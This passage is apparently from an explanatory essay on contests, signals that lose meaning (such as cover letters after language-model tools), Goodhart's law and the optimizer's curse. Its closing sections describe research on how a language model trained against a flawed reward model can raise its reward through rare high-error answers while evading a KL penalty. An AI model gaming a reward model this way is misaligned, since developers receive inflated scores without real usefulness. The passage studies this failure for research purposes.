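Together the players spend V(n − 1) ÷ n. Each player's 1/n chance of winning the prize is worth V ÷ n, so after subtracting her own spending she expects to gain V ÷ n². For a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Players | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
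| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Suppose ten players each spend 9 to compete for a prize worth 100. If they have equal chances of winning, each expects to gain 1, so a safe alternative worth 5 is the better choice. Someone who could have the prize unopposed would gain 100 by pursuing it. The contest lowers the expected value of pursuing the prize to 1, although the prize itself is unchanged and the winner still comes out 91 ahead.

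If the alternative is worth 5, the contest is worth entering with up to four players. If people could see how many had already entered, the fifth would stay away, as a berry-picker would from a full field. Ten players might still enter if they all had to decide at the same time, or if they had no alternative, since competing for an expected gain of 1 is better than giving up.

The derivation assumes that effort only improves a player's chance of winning. This fits lobbyists competing for a licence better than scientists competing to make a vaccine. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, points out that effort in a competition for promotion adds to the firm's output, and that research races may benefit people outside them. If the 90 that ten players spent also produced something worth 90 to others, nothing would be wasted, though the players would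 gain as little as before.

### Overspending in the laboratory

Effort in real contests is hard to measure, so most of the evidence on spending comes from experiments. In the first, which Millner and Pratt published in 1989, pairs of students competed for $8. The formula gives spending of $2 each, but the students spent significantly more on average. Sheremeta reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%, and in some studies players lost money on average.

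The more players there are, the less they can overspend before they lose money on average. If two players compete for a prize of 100 and each overspends by 72%, they each spend 43 instead of 25 and still gain 7 on average. Ten players who overspend by the same percentage each spend about 15.5 and lose about 5.5 on average, so they would do better to spend nothing. In general, n players lose money on average once they overspend by more than 1 ÷ (n − 1), which is 100% for two players and 11% for ten.

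Larger groups also seem to overspend by more. In an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. At that rate, the nine players together spent nearly three times the prize's value.

One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. Players can spend any amount up to their endowment, the sum of money they are given, so a confused player who picks an amount at random will spend half of it on average. Sheremeta tested this in a game with four players and a prize of 120, for which the formula gives 22.5. Players with an endowment of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with 40 spent 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 expected from random choices. The two studies without significant overspending also had low spending limits. But players with a larger endowment might spend more simply because they are richer.

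Some people also pay for the pleasure of winning. At the end of another of Sheremeta's experiments, players could compete at their own expense for a prize of zero, and more than 40% did. Those who spent more on the zero prize had also tended to spend more on the real one. If this pleasure explained all of the typical overspending, winning would have to be worth an extra 72% of the prize, since spending in the formula is proportional to V. Players who value winning that much may lose money without being worse off.

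People probably overspend less as they gain experience. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment on Sheremeta's review, reanalysed the same 30 studies and found more overspending in contests that people played only once than in repeated ones. Two earlier analyses had found no such difference, and Chowdhury and Marini warn that the pooled data fall short of the usual standards for combining studies. People also don't overspend in every kind of competition. In rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins and luck affects each performance, average effort is close to what theory predicts.

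### Taxes, caps and lotteries

Frank proposes a tax on positional spending, modelled on pollution charges. In the example of the extension and the holiday, a tax of 31 on extensions would reduce their private value to 69, just below the holiday's 70. Everybody would then choose the holiday and gain 56 instead of 40, and nobody would pay the tax. Frank rejects the objection that this panders to envy, arguing that the tax no more endorses envy than a pollution charge endorses pollution.

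The tax works only if the government knows how positional each good is. If the δ for holidays were really 0.6, the same as for extensions, each family would gain only 28 when they all took the holiday, and the tax would have left each of them 12 worse off. The survey results for leisure differ enough to make this a serious worry.

Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein's *Assume the Positional* accepts that positional scarcity is real but argues that various mechanisms already reduce the waste. It also argues that Frank overstates the case for government action, for example by assuming that people won't find voluntary ways to deal with the externalities. Critics also fear that the tax on consumption would slow innovation, because rich buyers of early mobile phones helped pay for the cheap ones that followed. Frank answered that the tax would shift money into investment, which also pays for innovation.

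Even a tax set at the right level might not benefit everyone. *Cardinal Sins?* examines a model in which people mostly consume more than they would if they didn't care about status. The consumption levels that maximise total welfare can leave the rich worse off than before, because they have to pay for the harm their spending does to people below them. The paper compares this to a factory that pollutes a river, where cleaning up can be worthwhile overall and still cost the owner money.

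In theory, a cap on effort can make the contest worth more than the safe alternative again. If nobody in the ten-player contest may spend more than 4.5, each player spends exactly 4.5, still has a 10% chance of winning and expects to gain 5.5. The experiments with low endowments also suggest that a limit reduces mistakes. But somebody has to enforce a cap, and competitors can move their spending to whatever it doesn't cover. For example, job candidates who may not buy expensive suits can pay for interview coaching instead. A cap on research spending might also prevent useful discoveries.

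A lottery with free and equal tickets removes the spending, so each of ten players expects to gain 10. That would attract more people. If entrants had to give up the safe alternative worth 5, people would keep joining until there were 20 entrants, each expecting to gain 5. The group would then be no better off than if the prize had never existed. To avoid this, the organiser would have to limit entry or let people keep their alternatives.

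A lottery also doesn't favor the person who would make the best use of the prize. If the prize is worth 300 to one woman and 100 to each of nine other people, she wins the draw only one time in ten. In a contest she would spend more than her rivals and win more often, but all ten would lose what they spent.

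## Signals that lose their meaning when everyone can send them

When both job candidates in the earlier example bought a suit, the employer learned nothing from it. The employer could have learned something if suits had been much harder for weak candidates to get than for strong ones. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used this idea, with education as his main example, to explain how workers can convince employers of an ability that employers can't see. A signal, in this sense, is an action that takes money, time or effort and that other people treat as evidence of a hidden quality.

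### When a signal works and when it stops working

Suppose 100 people apply for jobs. Half are able workers, worth 100 each to an employer, and half are less able, worth 40 each. Employers can tell them apart only by their cover letters, and competition makes employers pay each applicant what people with similar letters are worth on average. For an able worker, the time and trouble of writing a carefully tailored letter is as bad as losing 20. Less able workers find it harder, and for them the equivalent loss is spread evenly from 60 to 100.

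If employers believe that only able workers write tailored letters, they pay 100 to applicants with one and 40 to everybody else. The letter therefore raises a worker's pay by 60. An able worker gains 40 by writing it, and none of the less able gain anything, so the employers' belief is correct. In general, a letter separates the two groups if

cost to an able worker < rise in pay < cost to a less able worker

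The letter itself doesn't have to be useful. It is informative because it costs able workers less.

Now suppose a new tool halves everyone's costs. Some of the less able start writing tailored letters, which lowers the average worth of senders and so reduces how much a letter raises pay. This stops when 25 of the less able are writing letters. The average sender is then worth (50 × 100 + 25 × 40) ÷ 75 = 80, so a letter raises pay by 40, and only those 25 of the less able have costs below that. If costs halve again, everybody writes one.

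| Cost to an able worker | Cost to a less able worker | Less able workers who send a letter | Average worth of a sender | Able worker's pay minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 to 100 | 0 of 50 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | 30 to 50 | 25 of 50 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 15 to 25 | 50 of 50 | 70 | 65 |

The last row assumes that employers would still consider an applicant without a letter less able. Able workers are worse off than when letters were expensive, but they can't stop writing them without their pay dropping to 40.

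Nobody's ability has changed, so "sent a tailored letter" has lost value only as evidence. That loss is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the employer could instead hire someone with a good record of past jobs, worth 75 on average. The letter-writer would be the better choice in the first two rows and the worse choice in the third.

Applicants don't necessarily save effort overall when each letter takes less effort, either. Their total effort on letters is 1,000 in the first row, 1,375 in the second and 1,250 in the third. It falls to zero only if letters take no effort at all.

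Employers might respond to the tool by expecting letters that take twice as much work, which would restore the original effort and separate the two groups again. A signal can therefore still work after it becomes easier to send, if the standard can rise to compensate. But if a tool can write any letter without effort, however elaborate, no standard will separate the two groups.

### Cover letters before language models

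Language models have made cover letters almost effortless to write, and the online labour market Freelancer.com kept detailed records while this happened. Employers there post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal that serves as a cover letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications.

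They measured a worker's effort as the time between first opening a job post and submitting an application. This averaged about a minute and a half before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. To measure tailoring, they had a language model grade each letter against the job post on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood the task. The other four were about general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. A letter that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. Scores could range from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other.

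Before ChatGPT, workers whose letters scored higher were much more likely to win the job. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. Employers couldn't see how long anyone had spent on an application, but effort predicted the score, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same worker. Among workers who were hired, both effort and the score predicted whether they would complete the job with a five-star rating. Controlling for effort reduced the score's predictive power by about 41%, so much of what employers learned from a letter seems to have been how much effort the worker had put in.

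This fits Spence's theory but doesn't prove it. Only hired workers have ratings, and an employer who hired someone despite a poor letter probably had another reason to trust them. Galdin and Silbert argue that this selection would make letters look less informative than they were.

### What changed when the tools arrived

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some paying members a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. By spring 2024, the average score for all letters had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters written with the tool averaged 11.9. The average number of applications per job had also risen, from 29 to 63.

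Employers now valued an improvement of one standard deviation in the score as much as a price cut of about $15, down from $26. The score no longer predicted who would complete the job with five stars, although effort still did. Employers could still tell letters apart, since scores varied more than before, but a good letter was no longer evidence of effort.

Among letters written with the tool, those that took more effort tended to score lower. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a letter that took 15 seconds before ChatGPT would score about 4.3, and one that took four minutes about 6.7. With the tool, the quick letter would score about 12.5 and the slow one about 9.8. A likely reason is that the tool's draft already repeats the details of the job post, so editing can lower the score more than it can raise it. Workers may also spend the most time on drafts that came out badly. Even so, the slow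 letter written with the tool scores well above the 6.7 estimated for a typical four-minute letter written without it.

These are measured results, but they compare two periods that differed in other ways. Language models may also have changed which coding jobs people post and how well freelancers do them. The records don't show who wrote a letter with ChatGPT and pasted it in.

### A simulated market without informative letters

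Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by modeling the pre-ChatGPT market and then simulating it with letters that take no effort to write and convey no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Losing the signal accounts for only part of this change. Able workers also tend to need more money to take a job, perhaps because they have better alternatives. Without informative letters, competition shifts to price, which favors cheaper, less able workers. If able workers had been the cheaper ones, hiring on price would have made up for much of the lost information. Employers could learn little about ability from workers' visible characteristics, such as platform reputation, which explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

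The total loss was much smaller than the change in who got hired. Workers' gains from the market fell by 4%, while employers' gains rose slightly because lower wages more than made up for worse hires. Their combined gains fell by about 1%.

None of these figures records who was hired after ChatGPT. Ability is inferred, not measured directly, from how much effort workers put into their applications. This assumes, as Spence did, that the effort is easier for able people. The model can't be used to test that assumption, and its "ability" may include keenness or spare time. The simulation also treats letters as completely uninformative, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It is therefore best read as an estimate of what might happen if letters stopped carrying any information.

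### Comparing workers with and without the tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch on 19 April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September of that year. They scored each letter's tailoring from 0 to 1 by how many distinctive words it shared with the job post.

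Only members on the more expensive plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had it. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change among people without access from the change among people with access. For example, if tailoring rose by 0.03 among people with access and by 0.01 among those without, the tool's estimated effect is 0.02, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

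The actual estimate was 0.021, an increase of 19% from the earlier average. Many workers with access rarely used the tool, and for letters written with it the estimated increase was about 160%. Workers who had written poorly tailored letters improved most, so good and bad writers became harder to tell apart. Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback, a private message from the employer, by about 5%. Cui and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because it doesn't hold if the assumption is slightly wrong.

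The assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend is open to question. Workers with access submitted about 19 applications per active week, compared with 2 for those without. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so Cui and colleagues had to assume that its effects had settled by then. Their result for tailoring holds up well when they relax the assumption of a shared trend.

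The study's best-known figure comes from a simpler comparison of all applications before and after the launch. Before it, a letter that scored 0.1 higher had a callback rate about 0.37 percentage points higher. Afterwards the difference was about 0.18 percentage points, a fall of 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Everybody was competing in the same market, so the comparison had no unaffected group, and GPT-4 or general publicity about AI could have caused some of the fall.

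Tailoring also lost value for workers who didn't use the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Since employers couldn't be sure which letters were written with the tool, people who still wrote their own got less credit for them, just as the able workers did in the example. Employers who had hired on the platform before the launch reacted more strongly than those who hadn't, perhaps because they noticed how much the letters had changed.

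Employers gave more weight to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past reviews, became 22% stronger, though the link between reputation and job offers hardly changed. Good records gained importance relative to good letters, but the two did not fully swap places. This shift puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no record to show. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, 71% of applicants had never won a job on the platform.

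Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, the share of jobs filled, or the share completed. One reason may be that tailoring had little effect on any single decision even before the launch, when it explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks. The data also cover only the first five months after the launch. Most employers in this market can read reviews of past work, whereas a university that relies on application essays has fewer other ways to judge applicants.

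The two studies measured tailoring differently, and both found that employers came to care much less about it. But they studied the same platform and some of the same events, so they are not independent evidence about job markets in general. Their data end in 2023 and 2024, before applicants had today's more capable writing tools.

### When higher stakes reveal skill at gaming

Spence's letters lost their meaning because they became easy to send. A measure can also become less informative because more depends on it, even if it gets no easier to manipulate. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows how this happens when people differ both in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about people's gaming ability and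 less about their natural actions.

Search engines are a good example. A website's score depends on how relevant it is, but also on how skilled its owner is at pushing it up the results. In a simple version of the model that Frankel and Kartik use in a later paper,

score = relevance + β × gaming ability

where β is the weight that the search engine gives to the score when it ranks sites. The more the score matters, the harder owners work to raise it.

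Suppose relevance has a standard deviation of 1, gaming ability has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. If the engine gives the score a weight of β, the score's variance is 1 + 4β², where the 1 comes from relevance. Relevance then accounts for all of the variance if the engine ignores the score, half at a weight of 0.5, and only a fifth at a weight of 1. At a weight of 1, a site with a high score probably has an owner who is good at gaming.

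If every owner gamed equally well, say by adding 10 points, the engine could subtract 10 from every score and lose no information. It can't do this when some owners add 20 points and others none, because it has no record of how much each one added.

### Why it can pay to use less of the data

In the later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight the search engine should give the score. The engine places each site at β times its score, after removing the average effect of gaming, and wants this to match the site's relevance. With the numbers above, the average squared error is

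(1 − β)² + 4β⁴

The first term is the cost of responding too little to real differences in relevance. The second is the cost of responding to gaming.

| Weight on the score (β) | Share of variance in scores due to relevance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.42 | 59% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20% | 4.00 |

Before owners respond, putting full weight on the score gives an error of 0, and ignoring the score gives an error of 1. After they respond, full weight gives an error of 4, so the ranking of the two policies reverses and the engine would do better to ignore the score.

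If the engine's operators notice the problem, they might collect new data and recalculate the best weight. With these numbers, the best weight for owners' current behaviour equals the share of variance due to relevance. Starting from a weight of 1, the operators would therefore cut it to 0.2. Owners would then mostly stop gaming, the score would look reliable again, and the operators would raise the weight to 0.86. The swings would shrink only slowly as the weight approached 0.5, where recalculating would leave it unchanged.

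Frankel and Kartik's main result is that even the weight where the engine settles, 0.5, is too high. The best weight here is about 0.42. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.5 barely reduces accuracy on the current data, because 0.5 is the best weight for that data. But it also reduces gaming, which makes every score more informative.

The lower weight is hard to maintain. When the engine uses 0.42, a weight of 0.59 looks best on the data, and anyone looking only at the latest figures would raise it. If owners expect this, they will go back to gaming. The engine therefore has to commit in advance to using less of the data than seems best. A dominant search engine may be able to do this, but a bank with many competitors would probably lose business if it made less use of credit scores than they do. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that government intervention might improve on the market's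 result.

Other remedies make the measure harder to target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses keeping metrics secret, randomly changing how much each part counts, and setting a minimum standard rather than a quantity to maximise. Secrecy reduces gaming because people don't know what to manipulate, but it can make a system seem unfair, and people can't improve in response to a measure they don't know about.

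### Strategic classification and performative prediction

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. A designer announces a classifier, which is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as loan applicants to accept or reject. People then spend money or effort to change their data and get a better result, so the designer tries to choose a rule that will work well after those changes.

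Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose credit score would naturally be at least 600, and everyone can easily add up to 30 points by opening and closing accounts. A cut-off of 630 then accepts exactly the people the bank wants, though those with natural scores between 600 and 630 must manipulate their score to get a loan they deserve. If only half of the applicants know the trick, this difference in gaming ability again leads to mistakes. An honest applicant with 615 is refused, while someone with a natural score of 605 who knows the trick gets a loan.

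In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named a broader idea, performative prediction. A prediction is performative if making it and acting on it changes the outcome it predicts, whether or not anyone is gaming it. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because it predicts that she is likely to default, the higher payments may cause her to default. The prediction then looks accurate, although she might have repaid a cheaper loan.

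This literature calls a model stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, and optimal if it does best when all the effects of using it are counted. The search engine's weight of 0.5 is stable, and 0.42 is optimal. Retraining on fresh data can at best find the stable model.

### When gaming does little harm

A signal can stay informative even when people manipulate it. In Spence's model, all workers may put more into a signal than they would if nobody were watching, but employers can still tell them apart as long as the abler workers put in more than the rest. Frankel and Kartik point out that a decision-maker gains nothing from underusing the data in this case. Their result that underusing data can help depends on people differing in their ability to game the signal, which obscures the quality the decision-maker wants to measure. They also assume that effort spent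 on gaming produces nothing useful.

A natural experiment in Brazil suggests that the assumption can fail. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) compared similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students widened when the stakes were high, as one would expect if richer families paid for preparation, but the scores also predicted university performance better. Preparation may have taught students something they needed at university, or students may not have tried hard when the result didn't affect them.

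Preparing a signal can also prevent a rank reversal if it improves the quality the signal is supposed to indicate. In the example with 100 applicants, the average sender was worth 70 once everybody wrote letters, less than an applicant with a good record, who was worth 75. If preparing a letter had raised each less able worker's worth from 40 to 60, the average sender would have been worth 80 and still ranked first.

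A decision-maker can encourage useful effort by choosing what to reward. Students who sit near the front of a class tend to get better grades, but Manheim notes that giving marks for sitting there would only make grades a worse measure of learning. Marks for homework, however, may lead students to learn something. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) makes a case for giving less weight to features that, like the seat, only correlate with quality. This can help even if people manipulate those features as much as before, because it makes them compete harder on features that cause quality, where able people have the advantage.

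Writing cover letters by hand had this kind of benefit, since a worker had to read the job post before she could tailor a letter to it. A tool that writes the letter for her removes the need to read the post as well as the effort of writing, though she can still choose to read it. Cui and colleagues found that workers sent over three quarters of the letters written with the tool within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, her chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. She may have spent longer on the jobs that suited her best, so this doesn't show that editing improved her chances.

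Letters that take little effort to write may even help when applicants have no reason to exaggerate. Galdin and Silbert suggest that in a less crowded market, workers could use a language model to explain which kinds of job they want, as well as how good they are. A worker who prefers designing websites to repairing databases gains little by pretending otherwise, so employers can believe her even if the letter took her no effort.

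## Choosing the option that looks best

Freelancers' cover letters became worse evidence because people changed how they wrote them. But an employer can be disappointed even when nobody changes their behavior. Suppose she interviews ten applicants, scores them honestly and hires the one with the highest score. His score probably includes some good luck, so he will usually be less able than it suggested. This is the regressional error of Goodhart's law.

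### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Auctions have the same problem, and Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote about competitive bidding in a petroleum journal in 1971. *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky's article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of an item worth exactly $10 to everybody. Each bidder estimates its value and bids that amount. If the estimates are right on average and their errors have a standard deviation of $2, the highest bid averages about $12.30 with five bidders and about $15 with 100. The winner has usually overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. When firms compete for a contract by offering the lowest price, the winner has probably underestimated the cost.

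*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how one person comparing several options tends to be disappointed by the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by 0.85, on average. With 30 projects the average shortfall is about 2.0, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

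When people choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. Ben-Haim (2020) points out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the average error is zero for any option fixed in advance. But the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and sometimes higher. On average it therefore exceeds what the best option is worth, and the chosen option can't be worth more than that.

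The effect is smaller when the options differ a lot. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. The figures below come from their *Correction* (2007) because an error in the original simulation made the disappointment look too small.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
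| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The right choice can still disappoint. In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in bad decisions. But that estimate can distort later calculations. For example, a company might value a new factory by assuming that, whatever the market is like, it will choose the product with the higher estimated profit. If it adds up those higher estimates, it will overvalue the factory even if it always chooses as well as it can.

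People seem to make too little allowance for this. In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), Feiler described his research with Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova, which found that the less certain people are about their options, the more likely they are to overestimate the one they choose.

### When noise reverses the order

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, which describes what one would expect of an option before seeing its score. The result is the posterior mean, the best estimate of the option's value given both. If true values and errors are normally distributed and the prior mean is 0, the formula is

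posterior mean = score × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

Suppose the prior variance is 1. A charity has made a rough guess about one project and run a careful trial of another.

| Project | Score | Noise variance | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough guess | 10 | 9 | 10 × 1/10 = 1 |
| Careful trial | 3 | 1 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 |

The project with the much lower score is the better choice. If both scores had a noise variance of 9, the posterior means would be 1 and 0.3, and the project that scored 10 would stay ahead. Equal, normally distributed noise multiplies every score by the same fraction, so the gap shrinks from 7 to 0.7 but the order can't change.

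An option whose value is already known is an extreme case of unequal noise. In the example of three worthless projects, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who trusts it would often choose a worthless project over an option known to be worth 0.5. Adding more worthless projects makes this mistake more likely.

Unequal noise can do more damage when the options with the noisiest estimates are also the worst ones. An example on Arbital has five actions worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five actions that each lose $20, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time. Someone who always picks the action with the highest estimate will lose about $17 on average, when they could have gained $10.

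Noise can also reverse the order of options when its distribution is the same for all of them, if that distribution isn't normal. Suppose the true values of job applicants have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A machine reports the exact value 99 times in 100, and otherwise adds a random error between −50 and 50.

| Reported score | Chance that the score is exact | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
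| 2 | 99.8% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 57% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.1 |

An applicant who scores 3 is a much better choice than one who scores 5, because hardly anyone is truly worth 5 and a score that high nearly always comes from a fault in the scoring machine.

### How hard one can safely select

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy. It examines whether the measure and the goal are still correlated among the candidates who score highest on the measure, as selection becomes stricter. The paper calls the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation is close to zero, which makes stricter selection useless, and a strong one if the correlation is negative, which makes stricter selection harmful.

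Most of their results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so good and bad candidates are equally likely to benefit from an error of any given size. The outcome then depends on the discrepancy's tail, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The tail is heavy if they become rarer more slowly than at any exponential rate. For example, under one power law, an error twice as large is always an eighth as likely.

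Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, and a candidate passes if the measure exceeds a cut-off. The best possible candidate needs a slightly smaller error to pass than the worst. The table shows how many times more likely the best candidate is to pass than the worst.

| Distribution of errors | Cut-off of 10 | Cut-off of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 1 | About 15,000 | More than a trillion |
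| Exponential, with a mean of 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, a higher cut-off favours good candidates more and more strongly. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same once the cut-off is above 1. If candidates start evenly spread between 0 and 1, those who pass average 0.58, and raising the cut-off further doesn't change that average. This is the weak law. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the cut-off rises, so the average goal rises at first and then falls back towards its starting value of 0.5.

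Under the power law, a higher score can also become a bad sign. Errors above a large threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. If the cut-off is 10, the worst candidates, whose true value is 0, need an error of at least 10 to pass, so those who pass score 15 on average. The best candidates, whose true value is 1, need an error of at least 9, so those who pass score 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average. Among candidates who pass, higher scores therefore go with slightly worse candidates, as in the strong law.

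"Harmful" here means worse than selecting less strictly. If errors are independent of the goal, a better candidate is at least as likely to pass a cut-off as a worse one, so using a cut-off does at least as well on average as choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal among all candidates, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and errors are both normally distributed, however, a correlation of 0.99 keeps the measure informative until one selects about one candidate in 50 billion. A high correlation among ordinary candidates is therefore not very reassuring unless one also knows how large the errors can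 get.

The goal may also have a heavy tail. If its tail is heavier than that of the errors, the highest scores nearly always reflect real merit, and the measure becomes more reliable at the top. If the errors have the heavier tail, the measure eventually fails, but perhaps only when selection is very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

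### Why a penalty for change may not help

Developers of AI systems face this problem when they train a language model to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the language model's original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

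KL divergence = Σ P(x) × log (P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability of answer x before training and P(x) is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if training changes nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail when rewards have a heavy tail. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward, while keeping its divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by very rarely giving answers with enormous rewards.

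For example, suppose the average reward is about zero before training, and a model raises it by at least 10 in each row of the table below. The original chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ with the heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ with the light tail.

| Rewards of the rare answers | How often the trained model gives them | Divergence with a heavy tail | Divergence with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
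| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, using rarer answers doesn't reduce the divergence, because their original probability was so tiny. With the heavy tail, the divergence falls almost to zero. In the last row, the model gives its usual answers 99,999 times in 100,000. If the enormous rewards are errors, the model is hardly more useful than before, though its average reward has gone up. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

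They also proved that relaxing the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true value, and true value has a light tail but no upper limit. Heavy and light tails differ in much the same way when answers are selected above a cut-off without any KL penalty, so the problem isn't specific to measuring change with KL divergence.

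The proof shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, so the shortcut in the table didn't seem to work for these reward models. But the models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

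Other experiments have nevertheless found that true performance can fall as optimization pushes a model towards higher rewards. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value wouldn't cause that. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true value, though they don't rule out heavy tails in the reward models those experiments used.

### When errors depend on value

Even normally distributed errors that average zero can make the highest-scoring option a poor choice if some options have larger errors than others. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values have a standard deviation of 1. Options with a value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options are measured exactly. A score of 10 could come from an option worth 10, which is ten standard deviations above average. It is far more likely to come from an option worth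 at most 1 with an error of at least 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations. An option worth 3 scores exactly 3, so anyone who picks the highest score will pass it over for one that scores 10 and is almost certainly worth less.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence more systematically. It calls the law strong if the goal falls to its lowest possible value as selection becomes extreme, and weak if the goal stays below its highest. It adds a benign version, in which the goal still reaches its maximum although the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero among the selected candidates. By these definitions, the power-law errors in the earlier table produce a weak law, because the average goal only returns to 0.5.

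If goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the law is benign whether or not they are correlated. At high cut-offs, the average goal among those selected is roughly

cut-off × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. Suppose a is 4 and b is 1. If goal and discrepancy are independent, c is 0 and the average goal is 0.8 times the cut-off. If c is 1, the multiplier drops to 0.71, because errors now tend to favour good candidates and account for more of a high score. If c is −1, it rises to 1, because good candidates have to overcome unfavourable errors to pass.

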